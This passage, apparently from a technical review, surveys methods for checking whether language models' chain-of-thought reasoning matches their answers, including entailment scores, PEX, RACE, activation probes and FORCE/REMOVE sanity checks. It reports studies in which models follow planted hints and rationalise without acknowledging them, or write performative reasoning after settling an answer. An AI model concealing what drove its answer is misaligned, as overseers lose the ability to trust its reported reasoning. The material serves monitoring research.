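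The extraction makes a big difference. Wang and colleagues used an entailment model to predict false answers by looking for contradictions between several attempts at the same question. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the AUROC for five reasoning models was 0.58 to 0.66 with the original reasoning and 0.75 to 0.80 with the extracted steps. But the extractor has a serious flaw for consistency checks, because it receives the answer and looks for steps that lead to it. In the train example, it might keep the ten-minute wait and drop the conclusion that the train arrives at 15:45, which would remove the mismatch. Extracting the conclusion without showing the extractor the answer would be safer.

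The software could instead find sentences that cast doubt on earlier reasoning and remove whatever they retract. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) includes a classifier for such sentences that correctly labeled 93.75% of 400 test sentences. But the test had fewer borderline cases than real reasoning would, because the 200 sentences expressing doubt were GPT-written variations on ten originals, and the researchers had filtered the other 200 to exclude expressions of doubt.

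Entailment scores can also be features for a trained classifier. *ReScorer* (Mohta, de Silva and colleagues, 2024) fed 14 measures, including entailment, similarity and grammar, into a logistic regression that scored a model's reasons for classifying products. Computing the measures cost about $225 per million reasons, compared with $2,000 for an LLM judge queried several times per reason.

Human annotators had rated only 52 of the 2,962 original reasons as low quality, so Mohta and colleagues created more bad examples by pairing products with reasons written for other products. Their rank correlations convert to these AUROCs:

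| Test set | ReScorer | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original reasons only | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Original reasons plus reasons from a different task | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Original reasons plus reasons for another product in the same task | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| All of these | 0.81 | 0.77 |

ReScorer did best overall, but on the original reasons it did worse than guessing. That second result is rough, because the test set can have included only about ten of the naturally bad reasons. When trained without the artificial pairs, ReScorer reached 0.61 on the original reasons, the same as the judge. Its overall score of 0.81 is therefore weak evidence of how well it would find mismatches that a model produces by itself.

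### PEX: does the explanation make the answer more likely?

*A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness* (Zhao and Daumé, 2025) uses the answering model's own probabilities to measure whether an explanation supports the answer. The measure, called prediction–explanation consistency (PEX), is based on weight of evidence. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (Conti, Daka and colleagues, 2026) defines weight of evidence as the log of the ratio of a hypothesis's odds given the evidence to its odds without that evidence.

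Here, the hypothesis is that the answer is a rather than some alternative, ¬a, and the evidence is the explanation, e. For a question q, Bayes' rule gives

P(a | q, e) = P(e | q, a) P(a | q) / P(e | q)

and the same formula holds for ¬a. Dividing the first by the second cancels P(e | q). Taking logs and rearranging gives

log [P(e | q, a) / P(e | q, ¬a)] = log [P(a | q, e) / P(¬a | q, e)] − log [P(a | q) / P(¬a | q)]

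The left side compares how likely the model is to write this explanation for a and for ¬a. The right side is how much the explanation changes the log-odds of a. Zhao and Daumé define PEX by the left side, but their experiments use an adjusted version based on the right side, because the probability of a whole explanation is harder to estimate and depends on its length. The two versions would match exactly only if the model's probabilities obeyed Bayes' rule across different prompts, which is not guaranteed.

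The software calculates the adjusted score from two probabilities the model assigns to its answer, one given the question alone and one with the explanation added. Suppose the probability rises from 0.6 to 0.9. The odds rise from 1.5 to 9, so the score is ln(9/1.5), or about 1.79. If the probability falls to 0.5, the odds fall to 1 and the score is ln(1/1.5), or about −0.41. Scoring requires no new text, so it takes little compute if the model's probabilities are available.

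Zhao and Daumé tested PEX on telling genuine hotel and product reviews from fake ones. They wanted to catch explanations such as "uses a lot of positive language", which GPT-4 gave both for calling a review genuine and for calling one fake. They fine-tuned three models on the task and had them explain their answers. The PEX score was below zero for 85.6% of explanations from Mistral, 75.4% from Llama-2 and 61.7% from Yi-1.5. They summarise this as more than 62% of explanations lacking consistency, though the Yi-1.5 figure is slightly below that.

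A score below zero means only that the explanation lowered the model's confidence in the answer, so these scores don't show that most of the explanations contradicted their answers. The model may still have strongly favoured the answer, since a drop from 0.99 to 0.95 gives −1.65. The fine-tuned models had F1 scores of 93% to 94% and were probably already very confident. They had also learned the task from prompts without explanations, so adding any text might have lowered their confidence. Zhao and Daumé follow a convention that counts only scores above 2 as consistent, so the rise from 0.6 to 0.9 falls just short.

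The scores also depend on the wording of the prompt. Zhao and Daumé calculated them with three prompt formats and describe the results as relatively robust. But the lowest average rank correlation between two formats was about 0.26 (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings). With that correlation, the two formats rank roughly 37% of pairs of explanations in opposite orders. An operator would have to settle on one prompt before setting a threshold.

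They then used PEX to train the models. For each review, they sampled 80 explanations and ranked them by score. They applied direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to write the preferred text in a pair and less likely to write the other. The average score rose by 1.8 to 6.6 points, depending on the model and dataset, although Mistral's average on hotel reviews stayed below zero.

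A higher score could just mean that the models had learned to repeat their verdict in the explanation, since that would also make the answer more likely. To check for a real improvement, Zhao and Daumé trained a second model to imitate the first one's verdicts from 10 or 20 examples with explanations. On new reviews without explanations, the second model's F1 was 1.5 to 9.7 points higher when it had learned from explanations written after PEX training rather than before. It also did better than a model that had learned from the verdicts alone, so the explanations must have contained more than the verdict. This is indirect evidence that the explanations became more faithful on average, but it can't show whether any particular one is faithful. Once a developer has trained a model to score well on PEX, the score is no longer an independent check on that model.

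PEX has only been tested on questions with two possible answers, but it could extend to multiple choice by comparing the chosen option with all the others combined. In the train example, if option C has a probability of 0.3 from the question alone and 0.02 after the reasoning for B, the score is about −3.0, a clear mismatch.

### Comparing several attempts

More elaborate methods have the model answer the same question several times. RACE, the full system from Wang and colleagues, collects one normal answer and five more generated with some randomness. It extracts the main steps from each attempt's reasoning and adds up four scores.

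| Score | What makes it higher |
|---|---|
| Reasoning disagreement | Steps in the main reasoning contradict the reasoning in the other attempts |
| Answer disagreement | The answers from the other attempts differ in meaning |
| Poor reasoning–answer alignment | Given the main reasoning, a language model is uncertain about the other attempts' answers |
| Dropped content | More of the names and other entities in the original reasoning are missing from the extracted steps |

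A high total suggests that the main answer is false, so an operator would have to reverse the total to get a consistency score. RACE had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.91 across seven reasoning models and four question-answering datasets. It beat SINdex, a method that compares only the answers, in 27 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset.

Most of RACE's accuracy comes from comparing the attempts with each other. On HotpotQA, leaving out the reasoning–answer alignment score lowered AUROC by less than 0.01, while leaving out reasoning disagreement lowered it by 0.02 to 0.03. This may understate the value of alignment, because RACE adds the scores with equal weights even though they may vary over different ranges. When Wang and colleagues tuned the weights, alignment received 34% to 49% of the total weight, and AUROC rose by 0.004 to 0.045.

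Even so, RACE can miss an obvious mismatch, because the alignment score leaves out the main answer. Suppose the model's reasoning leads to B in all six attempts, but it gives C as its main answer and B in the other five. The other answers agree with each other and with the main reasoning, so the total score could be low. Checking whether the main reasoning entails the main answer would be more direct and take much less compute.

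In the timing test, a normal answer from an eight-billion-parameter model took 30.9 seconds, and the answer plus the RACE checks took 46.2 seconds, or 49% longer. The delay is fairly small because the graphics card generated all six attempts at once. The model still writes about six times as much text, so a customer paying per token would pay roughly six times as much for the output.

Hegde tried a different approach that usually needs only one extra query. The software turns the model's solution into a short program, changes a number in the question and runs the program to predict the new answer, then asks the model the changed question. If the model's answer matches the prediction, there is some evidence that the solution describes how the model handles such questions, which makes this closer to a test of faithfulness. Of the 847 solutions tested, 31.6% were correct, compared with 60.6%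 of those where the answers matched. A mismatch was weaker evidence, since it also occurred for 45.5% of the correct solutions, partly because the model got most of the changed questions wrong.

The most elaborate design is the Reasoning-Answer Faithfulness Score, or RAFS, published in July 2026. Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, propose it for mathematical reasoning when the correct answer is unknown. It combines four parts, each between 0 and 1:

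- P, whether the individual steps are valid
- S, whether the reasoning supports the answer, and whether changing an important step changes the answer as expected
- C, how far the answers agree across 16 extra attempts
- D, how similar the reasoning is among the attempts that reach the most common answer.

The score is a weighted geometric mean:

RAFS = 100 × P^w₁ × S^w₂ × C^w₃ × D^w₄

where the weights add up to 1. One bad part therefore lowers the score more than it would in an ordinary average. With equal weights, three parts at 0.9 and one at 0.1 give a score of 52, while an ordinary average would give 70.

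RAFS also covers more than consistency. In one of Shukla and colleagues' examples, the question is about the profit on an item bought for $40 and sold for $55. The reasoning gives 55 − 40 as 10, adds an unexplained $5 adjustment and reaches the correct answer of $15. A consistency classifier should pass this, but RAFS should flag it for the invalid steps. An operator looking for mismatches would have to check S separately.

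Shukla and colleagues estimate that RAFS would use 12 to 25 times as many tokens as a single answer. The lower figure seems too low, because 16 extra attempts of normal length would already use 16 times as many. RAFS gives no verdict unless at least two of its edits to the reasoning meet strict rules. If each edit had a 55% chance of meeting them, RAFS would give no verdict on 42.5% of answers after three tries and 13.1% after five. A lighter version uses four attempts and skips the edits. Shukla and colleagues have published no test results for either version.

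## Classifiers that read the model's internal activations

An activation probe is a classifier that takes as input the activations of the model that gave the answer. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A token's activations also depend on the tokens before it, so those for the last token of an answer can contain information about the question, the reasoning and the rest of the answer.

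Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, has 32 layers that each compute 2,560 activations per token, or about 82 million for a 1,000-token response. Most of the work of building a probe is deciding which of them to use.

### Building a probe

Suppose a developer has several thousand responses from one model, each labeled consistent or inconsistent. The developer first runs the question, reasoning and answer through the model and saves the activations. Developers usually try several layers, because nobody can tell in advance which will work best. The token position also matters. A probe that reads the last token of the answer has access to both the reasoning and the answer, but one that reads the last token of the reasoning can only predict a mismatch, because the model hasn't written its answer yet.

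A probe that uses more than one token has to pool their activations into a single list. If hₜ is the list for token t and there are T tokens, the common choices are:

- last token: h = h_T
- average: h = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T) / T
- maximum: each entry of h is the largest value of that entry in any of the T lists.

The developer then standardises each entry:

zⱼ = (hⱼ − mⱼ) / sⱼ

where mⱼ and sⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of entry j in the training data. This puts all the activations on the same scale. Logistic regression turns the standardised list, which has d entries, into a consistency score:

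score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d))

If the sum in the exponent is 0, the score is 0.5. If it is 2, the score is 0.88. Fitting the probe means finding the weights w and the constant b that minimise

−Σ [y ln(score) + (1 − y) ln(1 − score)] + λ Σ wⱼ²

where y is 1 for a consistent response and 0 for an inconsistent one. The first part grows when the probe gives low scores to consistent responses or high scores to inconsistent ones. The second part penalises large weights, which would otherwise let the probe memorise individual examples. With 2,304 activations per token, the probe has 2,304 weights and one constant, for a total of 2,305 parameters, the same number as in Alves and Vermeersch's probe.

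Finally, the developer validates the probe on questions it hasn't seen. The developer fits the weights on one set of questions, chooses the layer and λ on a second, and measures the finished probe's performance on a third. All responses to the same question have to stay in the same set. Otherwise the probe could do well by recognising questions, which may have helped the word-frequency classifier that Ahtisham and colleagues trained.

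*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) uses a similar recipe to distinguish genuine reasoning from reasoning that a model wrote to justify an answer it had been given. After standardising, it compresses each list to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the combinations of activations that vary most. It also repeats the analysis 200 times with permuted labels to measure what chance alone can produce, because the best of 32 layers will often look better than guessing even if none of them contains anything useful. Before reading the activations, it removes the instruction to justify a given answer, since a probe could otherwise just detect that instruction.

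### Last token, average or maximum

*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, May 2026) compared the three kinds of pooling in probes that read a model's activations from the prompt and the chain of thought and predicted whether the final response would be harmful. The comparison covered seven reasoning models and four kinds of training text. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the models.

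| Training text | Last token | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own reasoning and responses | 0.855 | 0.954 | 0.960 |
| Conversations from a labelled dataset | 0.787 | 0.924 | 0.940 |
| The same conversations inside a template | 0.705 | 0.931 | 0.921 |
| Only the responses, inside a template | 0.533 | 0.844 | 0.878 |
| All four | 0.720 | 0.913 | 0.925 |

Using the last token did worse than either alternative in all 28 combinations of model and training text, but it trailed the maximum by about 10 points instead of 34 when the probe was trained on the model's own reasoning. The templates end with a stock phrase such as "The above content is", so a last-token probe trained on them learns from a position that never occurs in real use. This probably explains much of its poor average.

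Last-token scores also changed by 0.26 on average from one token to the next, so whether a response cleared a threshold could depend on which token the software scored.

The average and the maximum were close here, but they may differ more when a classifier scores consistency, because a mismatch may show up at a single token, whereas harmful content tends to affect much of a text. If an activation is 4 at one token and 0 at the other 399, the average is 0.01 and the maximum is 4. But the maximum can also preserve traces of an idea that the model considered and rejected, such as the ten-minute wait at the junction.

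These probes were far larger than a logistic regression. Each had between 46 and 86 million parameters and passed the activations from 12 to 14 layers through small neural networks before pooling. In 3% to 12% of cases, depending on the model and dataset, either the reasoning or the response was harmful, but not both. These cases are the most like a mismatch, and the probes performed poorly on them. The max-pooled probe detected only about 40% of them at a false-positive rate of 5%. Its high overall AUROC therefore comes mostly from responses that agree with their reasoning.

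### Detecting the influence of a hint

In *Catching rationalization in the act* (March 2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin make the most direct comparison between a probe and an LLM judge on stated reasoning. They planted hints in multiple-choice questions and trained probes to detect whether a hint had changed the answer.

The study used three open-weight models: Qwen-3-8B with thinking enabled, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B. The questions came from MMLU (general knowledge), ARC-Challenge (science), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and AQuA (algebra). Each set was split into 3,200 training questions and 800 test questions, except ARC-Challenge, which had 800 and 200. Each model answered every question first without a hint, then once for each answer option with a hint pointing to that option.

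The hints took three forms. One attributed the suggested answer to an expert, and another put it in a tag labelled as the correct choice. The third placed it in an earlier turn as if the model had already given that answer, and included a request for the model to explain its reasoning.

Applied to the train question with a hint for C, the labels work like this:

| Label | Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint |
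|---|---|---|
| Motivated | B | C |
| Resistant | B | B |
| Aligned | C | C |

The earlier-turn hints produced the most motivated answers and the tag hints produced the fewest. Models followed the hints least often on algebra, where they could work out the answer, and more often on everyday knowledge. For the expert and tag hints, Mirtaheri and Belkin discarded any response whose reasoning contained the word "hint", "expert" or "metadata", to keep only cases where the model didn't openly acknowledge the hint.

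Their main probe was a Recursive Feature Machine, which scores a response by its similarity to the training examples. The similarity of two lists of activations, x and x′, is

K(x, x′) = exp(−√((x − x′)ᵀ M (x − x′)) / L)

where L controls how fast similarity falls with distance and the matrix M determines which differences count. Training alternates between fitting a predictor with the current M and updating M to emphasise the directions in which the prediction changes most. For Llama, with 4,096 activations per token, M alone has about 16.8 million entries. A plain linear probe usually did somewhat worse, although it was the better choice for Llama when it read the end of the reasoning.

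The test run after the reasoning used only answers that matched the hint, and the probes had to separate motivated answers from aligned ones. The comparison judge, GPT-5 nano, received the prompt, the reasoning, the answer and a description of the hint. The probes had a higher AUROC for all three models, by a wide margin for Qwen and Gemma and a smaller one for Llama. Probes that used activations from before the model wrote any reasoning did about as well as the judge did with the full text.

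Mirtaheri and Belkin also tried a harder task, in which the probe had to predict, before any reasoning, which answers would be motivated and which would be anything else, including resistant. The AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.82, which is well above guessing, but at 0.65 the probe would rank more than a third of pairs in the wrong order.

The comparison favours the probes in several ways. GPT-5 nano is a small model, and a stronger judge might have done as well as the probes. The probes learned from thousands of labelled examples with the same type of hint, while the judge had only a prompt. For two of the three hint types, the keyword filter removed the responses that would have been easiest for a judge to classify. The hints were also planted in fixed formats, so the results don't show how well a probe would detect an influence it wasn't trained to detect.

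Another possible explanation for the probes' success is that they detect wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 70% of four-option questions right without a hint and follows right and wrong hints equally often. The hinted answer will then be correct in 70% of aligned cases but only 10% of motivated ones, because a motivated case always starts with a hint for an option the model hadn't chosen. A probe that detected only wrong answers would have an AUROC of 0.80. Mirtaheri and Belkin say they don't yet understand which features their probes rely on, so wrongness could be one of them.

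There is separate evidence that the hint leaves a trace in the model's activations. A probe could identify the hinted option at the end of the reasoning more than 86% of the time for Qwen and Gemma, and accuracy was high even when the model had resisted the hint. For Qwen on MMLU with the expert hint, accuracy at one middle layer was 99% at the start of the reasoning and 95% near the end, but it fell close to the 25% expected by chance partway through, so a probe that read only the middle of the reasoning would have missed the hint.

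### Decoding the answer before the reasoning

A model can also settle on an answer early without a hint. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested whether a model's final answer is already present in its activations before it starts to reason. They gave five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families yes-or-no questions on four tasks, with 500 questions for training and 500 for testing. The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the probe read the model's activations at the colon.

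This probe is even simpler than logistic regression. It averages the activations for questions the model went on to answer "yes", does the same for "no", and subtracts:

w = μ_yes − μ_no

The score for a new question is the cosine similarity between the model's activations on it and w. Cox and colleagues shuffled which option was A and which was B, so the probe couldn't succeed by predicting a letter.

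| Task | AUROC across the five models | Change in accuracy when the model reasons first (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Is this social behaviour acceptable? | 0.993–0.998 | −1.4 to +2.6 |
| Does this sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.988–1.000 | −10.4 to +11.8 |
| Is this sentence about sports plausible? | 0.808–0.961 | +7.4 to +11.2 |
| Does this conclusion follow from the premises? | 0.688–0.878 | −0.2 to +24.2 |

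Gemma 2 2B was right only 77.2% of the time on anachronisms, but the probe predicted the model's answer with an AUROC of 0.997. This suggests the probe was detecting the answer the model leaned toward rather than the correct one.

Cox and colleagues argue that answers are harder to decode when the model needs its reasoning to work them out. That fits the differences between tasks, but not the differences between models on the logic task. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning on that task, 24.2 points, yet its answers were the easiest to decode. The hardest to decode were those of Gemma 2 2B, which gained nothing from reasoning.

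They then added multiples of w to the activations while the model wrote. This often flipped the answer, and more often than adding a random vector of the same size at right angles to w. So the direction affects the answer as well as predicting it. But they were still adding the vector when the model wrote its final answer, so part of the effect may come from pushing the model towards a particular last word.

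An answer that a probe can decode early can still change. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But replacing it with reasoning that pointed to the opposite answer changed 52% to 78% of answers on anachronisms, a task whose answers were among the easiest to decode.

The results were also weaker for GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason. The AUROC was considerably lower on every task except anachronisms, and adding w had almost no more effect than adding a random direction. Most current models reason before they answer, so these results may be a better guide to them than the table above.

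### Comparing the decoded answer with the text

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied how early the final answer can be decoded in two larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B, and how long the text takes to reveal it. They stopped each chain of thought at many points and predicted the eventual answer in three ways: with a probe, by forcing the model to answer immediately, and by asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to infer the answer from the text so far.

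A linear probe on a single token got only 31.85% of DeepSeek-R1's answers right on MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of general-knowledge questions with four options. Boppana and colleagues therefore used an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. In its basic form, the weight of token t is

aₜ = e^(q·hₜ) / (e^(q·h₁) + … + e^(q·h_T))

where q is a list of numbers learned in training, and the pooled activations are the sum of aₜhₜ over all tokens. This probe averaged 87.98% across all positions in the reasoning. With random labels in training it fell to 28.24%, so it wasn't simply solving the questions by itself. The 87.98% may be slightly too high, because it is the test result for the best layer and settings of those they tried.

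On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were often accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the text monitor lagged well behind. In one example, a question about the term "New World Order", the probe gave B a probability above 90% from the first step. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times before settling on B. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning. *Reasoning Theater*, a summary on the website of Goodfire, where most of them work, adds that they don't mean to accuse the models of deception.

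The measure is the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rose as the model wrote more. A difference near zero means that the text revealed the answer about as fast as the probe could decode it from the activations.

| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, which usually require several steps. Boppana and colleagues conclude that models' reasoning is genuine on hard questions and performative on easy ones. The probes were trained only on the easier set, which could have made them slower to decode answers on the harder one. But forced answering, which needs no training, gave the same pattern, with values of 0.505 and 0.010 for DeepSeek-R1.

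The size of the gap also depends on the monitor's instructions. The monitor had to return "N/A" until the text showed a clear preference, so it could hardly identify the answer at the start. A monitor prompted to guess might have identified it sooner. Forced answering pushes the model to commit to an answer when it might have kept deliberating, a problem that *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) notes for its own, similar method.

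Early decoding also varies with the task. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped two small Qwen 2.5 models after each step of grade-school maths problems. The models could give the right answer after the first step in fewer than 5% of the problems they eventually solved.

### Is a decodable answer a decision?

Even if a probe can decode an answer, the model may not have settled on it. Reasoning often names several options, and just before the model writes one, its activations have to contain the information needed to produce it, so the probe could be detecting the next word rather than a settled answer.

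*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, November 2026) trained one probe to predict the next candidate answer the model would name and another to predict the final answer. The probes read Qwen3.5-4B's activations on puzzles with several candidate answers, just before the model first named a wrong candidate. The next-candidate probe was right 96.6% of the time. The final-answer probe was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing.

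Han and colleagues found the reverse with Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions, using an attention probe like the one in *Reasoning Theater*. The final answer was much easier to decode than the next option, even before the model had mentioned any option. When the model was wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5%. The two experiments used different models, tasks, positions and probes, so they can't say why the order reversed. Their objection is therefore weaker against *Reasoning Theater*, which used similar questions, than against probes that read a single token just before an option appears.

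*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tracked the answer a model favoured as it worked through a calculation, and found that this answer usually became stably correct only near the end. An answer decoded early may therefore still change.

### Why these scores can't replace a consistency score

These teams' probes detect harmful responses, the effect of a hint, or the answer a model will give, and no team trained a probe on consistency labels. The last two kinds of probe are relevant to faithfulness, but reasoning can be faithful without being consistent with the answer, or the reverse, as four versions of the train example show.

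| What happened | Consistency | Influence of the note |
|---|---|---|
| No note. The model reasons to 15:45 and answers B. | Pass | None |
| A note suggests C. The model adds a ten-minute wait, reaches 15:55 and answers C. | Pass | Yes |
| No note. The model reasons to 15:45 but writes C by mistake. | Fail | None |
| A note suggests C. The model reasons to 15:45 but follows the note and answers C. | Fail | Yes |

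A perfect probe for the note's influence would agree with a perfect consistency classifier on only two of the four rows. Real examples of the second row are easy to find. In one from Mirtaheri and Belkin, Qwen answered A without a hint and B with one, and argued for B without mentioning the hint. Their probe scored this response 0.954 for motivated reasoning, but a consistency classifier should pass it. The classifier should also pass the "New World Order" response, since its reasoning ends on the answer the model gave.

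A model that commits to an answer early can write reasoning that supports the answer or reasoning that doesn't. When Cox and colleagues pushed models towards wrong answers, some invented a false premise that supported the new answer, such as the claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others kept the right premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow. One noted that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest. In a random sample of 200 classified responses, all with answers produced by the same kind of intervention, an LLM judge decided that the conclusion followed from the reasoning in 52 and didn't in 148.

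A developer could still train a probe with the method at the start of this section, using activations read after the answer and labels for whether the reasoning matches it. Training on edited transcripts would be risky. The model would be processing an answer that it hadn't written and might assign a very low probability, so the probe could learn to detect unlikely answers instead of mismatches. Mismatches that the model produced itself would be safer to train on, but harder to collect.

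### Access and upkeep

An operator can only probe a model whose activations are available, such as an open-weight model or a company's own model. Services that sell access to closed models normally return only text. The operator could run that text through an open-weight model and probe that model instead, but the result would be a text classifier with no access to the activations of the model that wrote the answer.

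Each model also needs its own probe. A probe for Qwen3.5-4B takes 2,560 numbers as input, so it can't be used on Llama-3.1-8B, which produces 4,096. Even two models that produced the same number of values would use them differently. The best layer to read also varies by model. Mirtaheri and Belkin recovered hints most accurately from layer 20 in Qwen, layer 28 in Llama and layer 34 in Gemma. When a developer updates the answering model, the operator has to test the probe again and probably retrain it, which may require new labelled responses.

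Training can require a lot of storage. At two bytes per number, the 82 million activations from one 1,000-token response take up about 164 megabytes, and 5,000 such responses would take up 820 gigabytes. Running the finished probe requires much less. Once the developer has chosen a layer, the software can keep a running average or maximum of that layer's activations as the model writes and discard everything else, which leaves 2,560 numbers per response.

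## Testing whether the classifier uses the reasoning

A consistency classifier can get a high AUROC without comparing the reasoning with the answer. It may just flag the short replacement answers in edited transcripts. If most reasoning ends with a line like "so the right option is B", the classifier can compare only that line with the answer. To find out what a classifier relies on, a developer has to change one part of the input at a time and see how the scores change.

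### FORCE and REMOVE

Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) made two such changes in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* to test detectors that predict whether a model's answer is wrong. FORCE replaces the final answer with the correct one, in a standard format. REMOVE deletes the steps that state the answer. Both leave the rest of the reasoning alone, and each response keeps its original label, so a response that was wrong still counts as wrong after FORCE corrects its answer. A detector that assesses the reasoning should therefore still be able to separate right responses from wrong ones.

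The five models were Gemma-3-27B, GPT-OSS-120B, LLaMA-3-70B, Nemotron-30B and Amazon Nova Pro. They answered questions from four benchmarks:

- BBH-Tracking, puzzles about who holds which object after a series of swaps
- GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science questions
- MATH-500, competition maths problems
- CausalT5K, scenarios with a causal claim to accept or reject, from which the test used the environment and climate cases.

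Each model answered each question ten times, because all the detectors compare several attempts. The table shows the AUROCs that Zollicoffer and colleagues report, averaged over the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. The last column gives the biggest gap between FORCE and REMOVE in any combination.

| Detector | What it compares across attempts | FORCE | REMOVE | Biggest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
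| Exact-match repetition | Whether the answers are identical | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Semantic negentropy | Whether the responses mean the same | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Non-contradiction probability | Whether an entailment model finds contradictions | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| BERTScore consistency | Similarity of individual words in context | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Cosine similarity | Similarity of whole responses | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.16 |
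| Semantic embedding uncertainty | How widely the responses' meanings spread | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| RACE | Reasoning and answers | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| TRACT | Wording and structure of the reasoning | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.08 |

RACE, the multi-attempt system from Wang and colleagues, showed the largest change. On the object puzzles with Nemotron-30B, its AUROC was 0.28 after FORCE and 0.76 after REMOVE. An AUROC of 0.28 is much worse than guessing, so correcting the answers made RACE usually rank wrong responses above right ones.

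The first two detectors scored exactly 0.50 after FORCE in all 20 combinations. This counts less against them than it seems to, because a detector that compares answers can't work when all the answers are the same. A small gap isn't necessarily good either, since non-contradiction probability usually changed little but was close to guessing after both changes.

### TRACT

TRACT is the detector that Zollicoffer and colleagues built themselves. It uses 11 simple features of the text, in three groups. The structure features include whether hedging words such as "maybe" become more frequent and whether step lengths become more erratic. The coherence features include question marks and words per step. The content features include how much the vocabulary differs between attempts, halfway through and at the end. For two steps, this difference is

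1 − (number of words in both) / (number of words in either)

so two steps that share 6 words out of 15 different words in total have a difference of 0.6.

The features in each group have equal weight, and a higher total means that the answer is more likely to be wrong:

score = structure + (1 − α)(coherence + content)

α = e^(−(w − 28)²/100)

where w is the average number of words per step. At 10 words per step, α is about 0.04 and all three groups count. At 28 it is 1 and only structure counts, because a question mark in flowing prose may be part of a careful explanation instead of a sign of confusion. However, α falls to 0.02 at 48 words per step, so the other two groups count again for text that is even more like prose.

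TRACT had the best average AUROC after both changes, though it ranged from 0.45 on the object puzzles with Nova Pro to 0.84 on the same puzzles with Nemotron-30B. It is stable partly because it deletes answer announcements before computing anything, so neither change should affect it. But on MATH-500 with Nemotron-30B, its AUROC fell from 0.76 on the original text to 0.63 after REMOVE. Either its filter missed some announcements or REMOVE deleted other text too.

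More importantly, TRACT never uses the final answer, so it can't check consistency however stable it is.

### The expected result for a consistency classifier

FORCE often changes whether a response is consistent. In the train question, the correct answer is B, and there are three cases to consider.

| Original response | After FORCE | What the consistency score should do |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons to B, answers B | Reasons to B, answers B | Stay high |
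| Adds a ten-minute wait and reasons to C, answers C | Reasons to C, answers B | Fall |
| Reasons to B, answers C | Reasons to B, answers B | Rise |

A good consistency classifier would therefore fail the test in its original form. Suppose that all correct answers have supporting reasoning and that 10% of wrong answers don't, which is towards the upper end of what Ovalle and colleagues found in English. A perfect classifier scores every consistent response 1 and every inconsistent response 0. Its AUROC for separating correct answers from wrong ones is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.55. After FORCE, the other 90% of the wrong responses become inconsistent, because their reasoning supported the answer that FORCE replaced. The AUROC rises to at least 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.95. A consistency classifier should show this jump, although in a correctness detector it would suggest too much dependence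 on the answer.

The developer should therefore relabel each response after FORCE and measure AUROC against the new labels. For REMOVE, the developer should keep the answer as a separate input and delete the announcements only from the reasoning, since deleting the answer from the whole response leaves nothing to check the reasoning against.

Zollicoffer and colleagues also showed the detectors GPQA Diamond responses one step at a time. Exact-match repetition and RACE responded most strongly when the final answer appeared, which the researchers call undesirable. A consistency classifier should also respond most strongly at that point, because until then it has no answer to compare with the reasoning.

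### Answer leakage

Reasoning leaks the answer if a reader can get the answer from it without following the argument, for instance because it contains the words "the answer is B". Leakage is normal, and most good reasoning ends by stating the answer. But a classifier can learn to treat reasoning as consistent whenever the answer stated in it matches the model's final answer, and it will then pass reasoning that states the answer and contains nothing else.

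Researchers met this problem earlier when they tried to measure the quality of explanations. They often scored an explanation by how much it helped an observer, usually another model, predict the answer, so an explanation that simply gave the answer away scored very well. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, used a small language model as the observer and counted an explanation as leaking if the observer could predict the answer from it without seeing the question. About 85% of the human-written explanations in one dataset leaked, and about 97% in another.

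One solution is to measure the improvement in the observer's accuracy separately for explanations that leak the answer and those that don't, then give the two groups equal weight. Suppose 90 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 35 points, while 10 don't leak and raise it by 5. The ordinary average is 32 points and the adjusted one is 20. The adjusted average can't be calculated if every explanation leaks, because the non-leaking group is empty.

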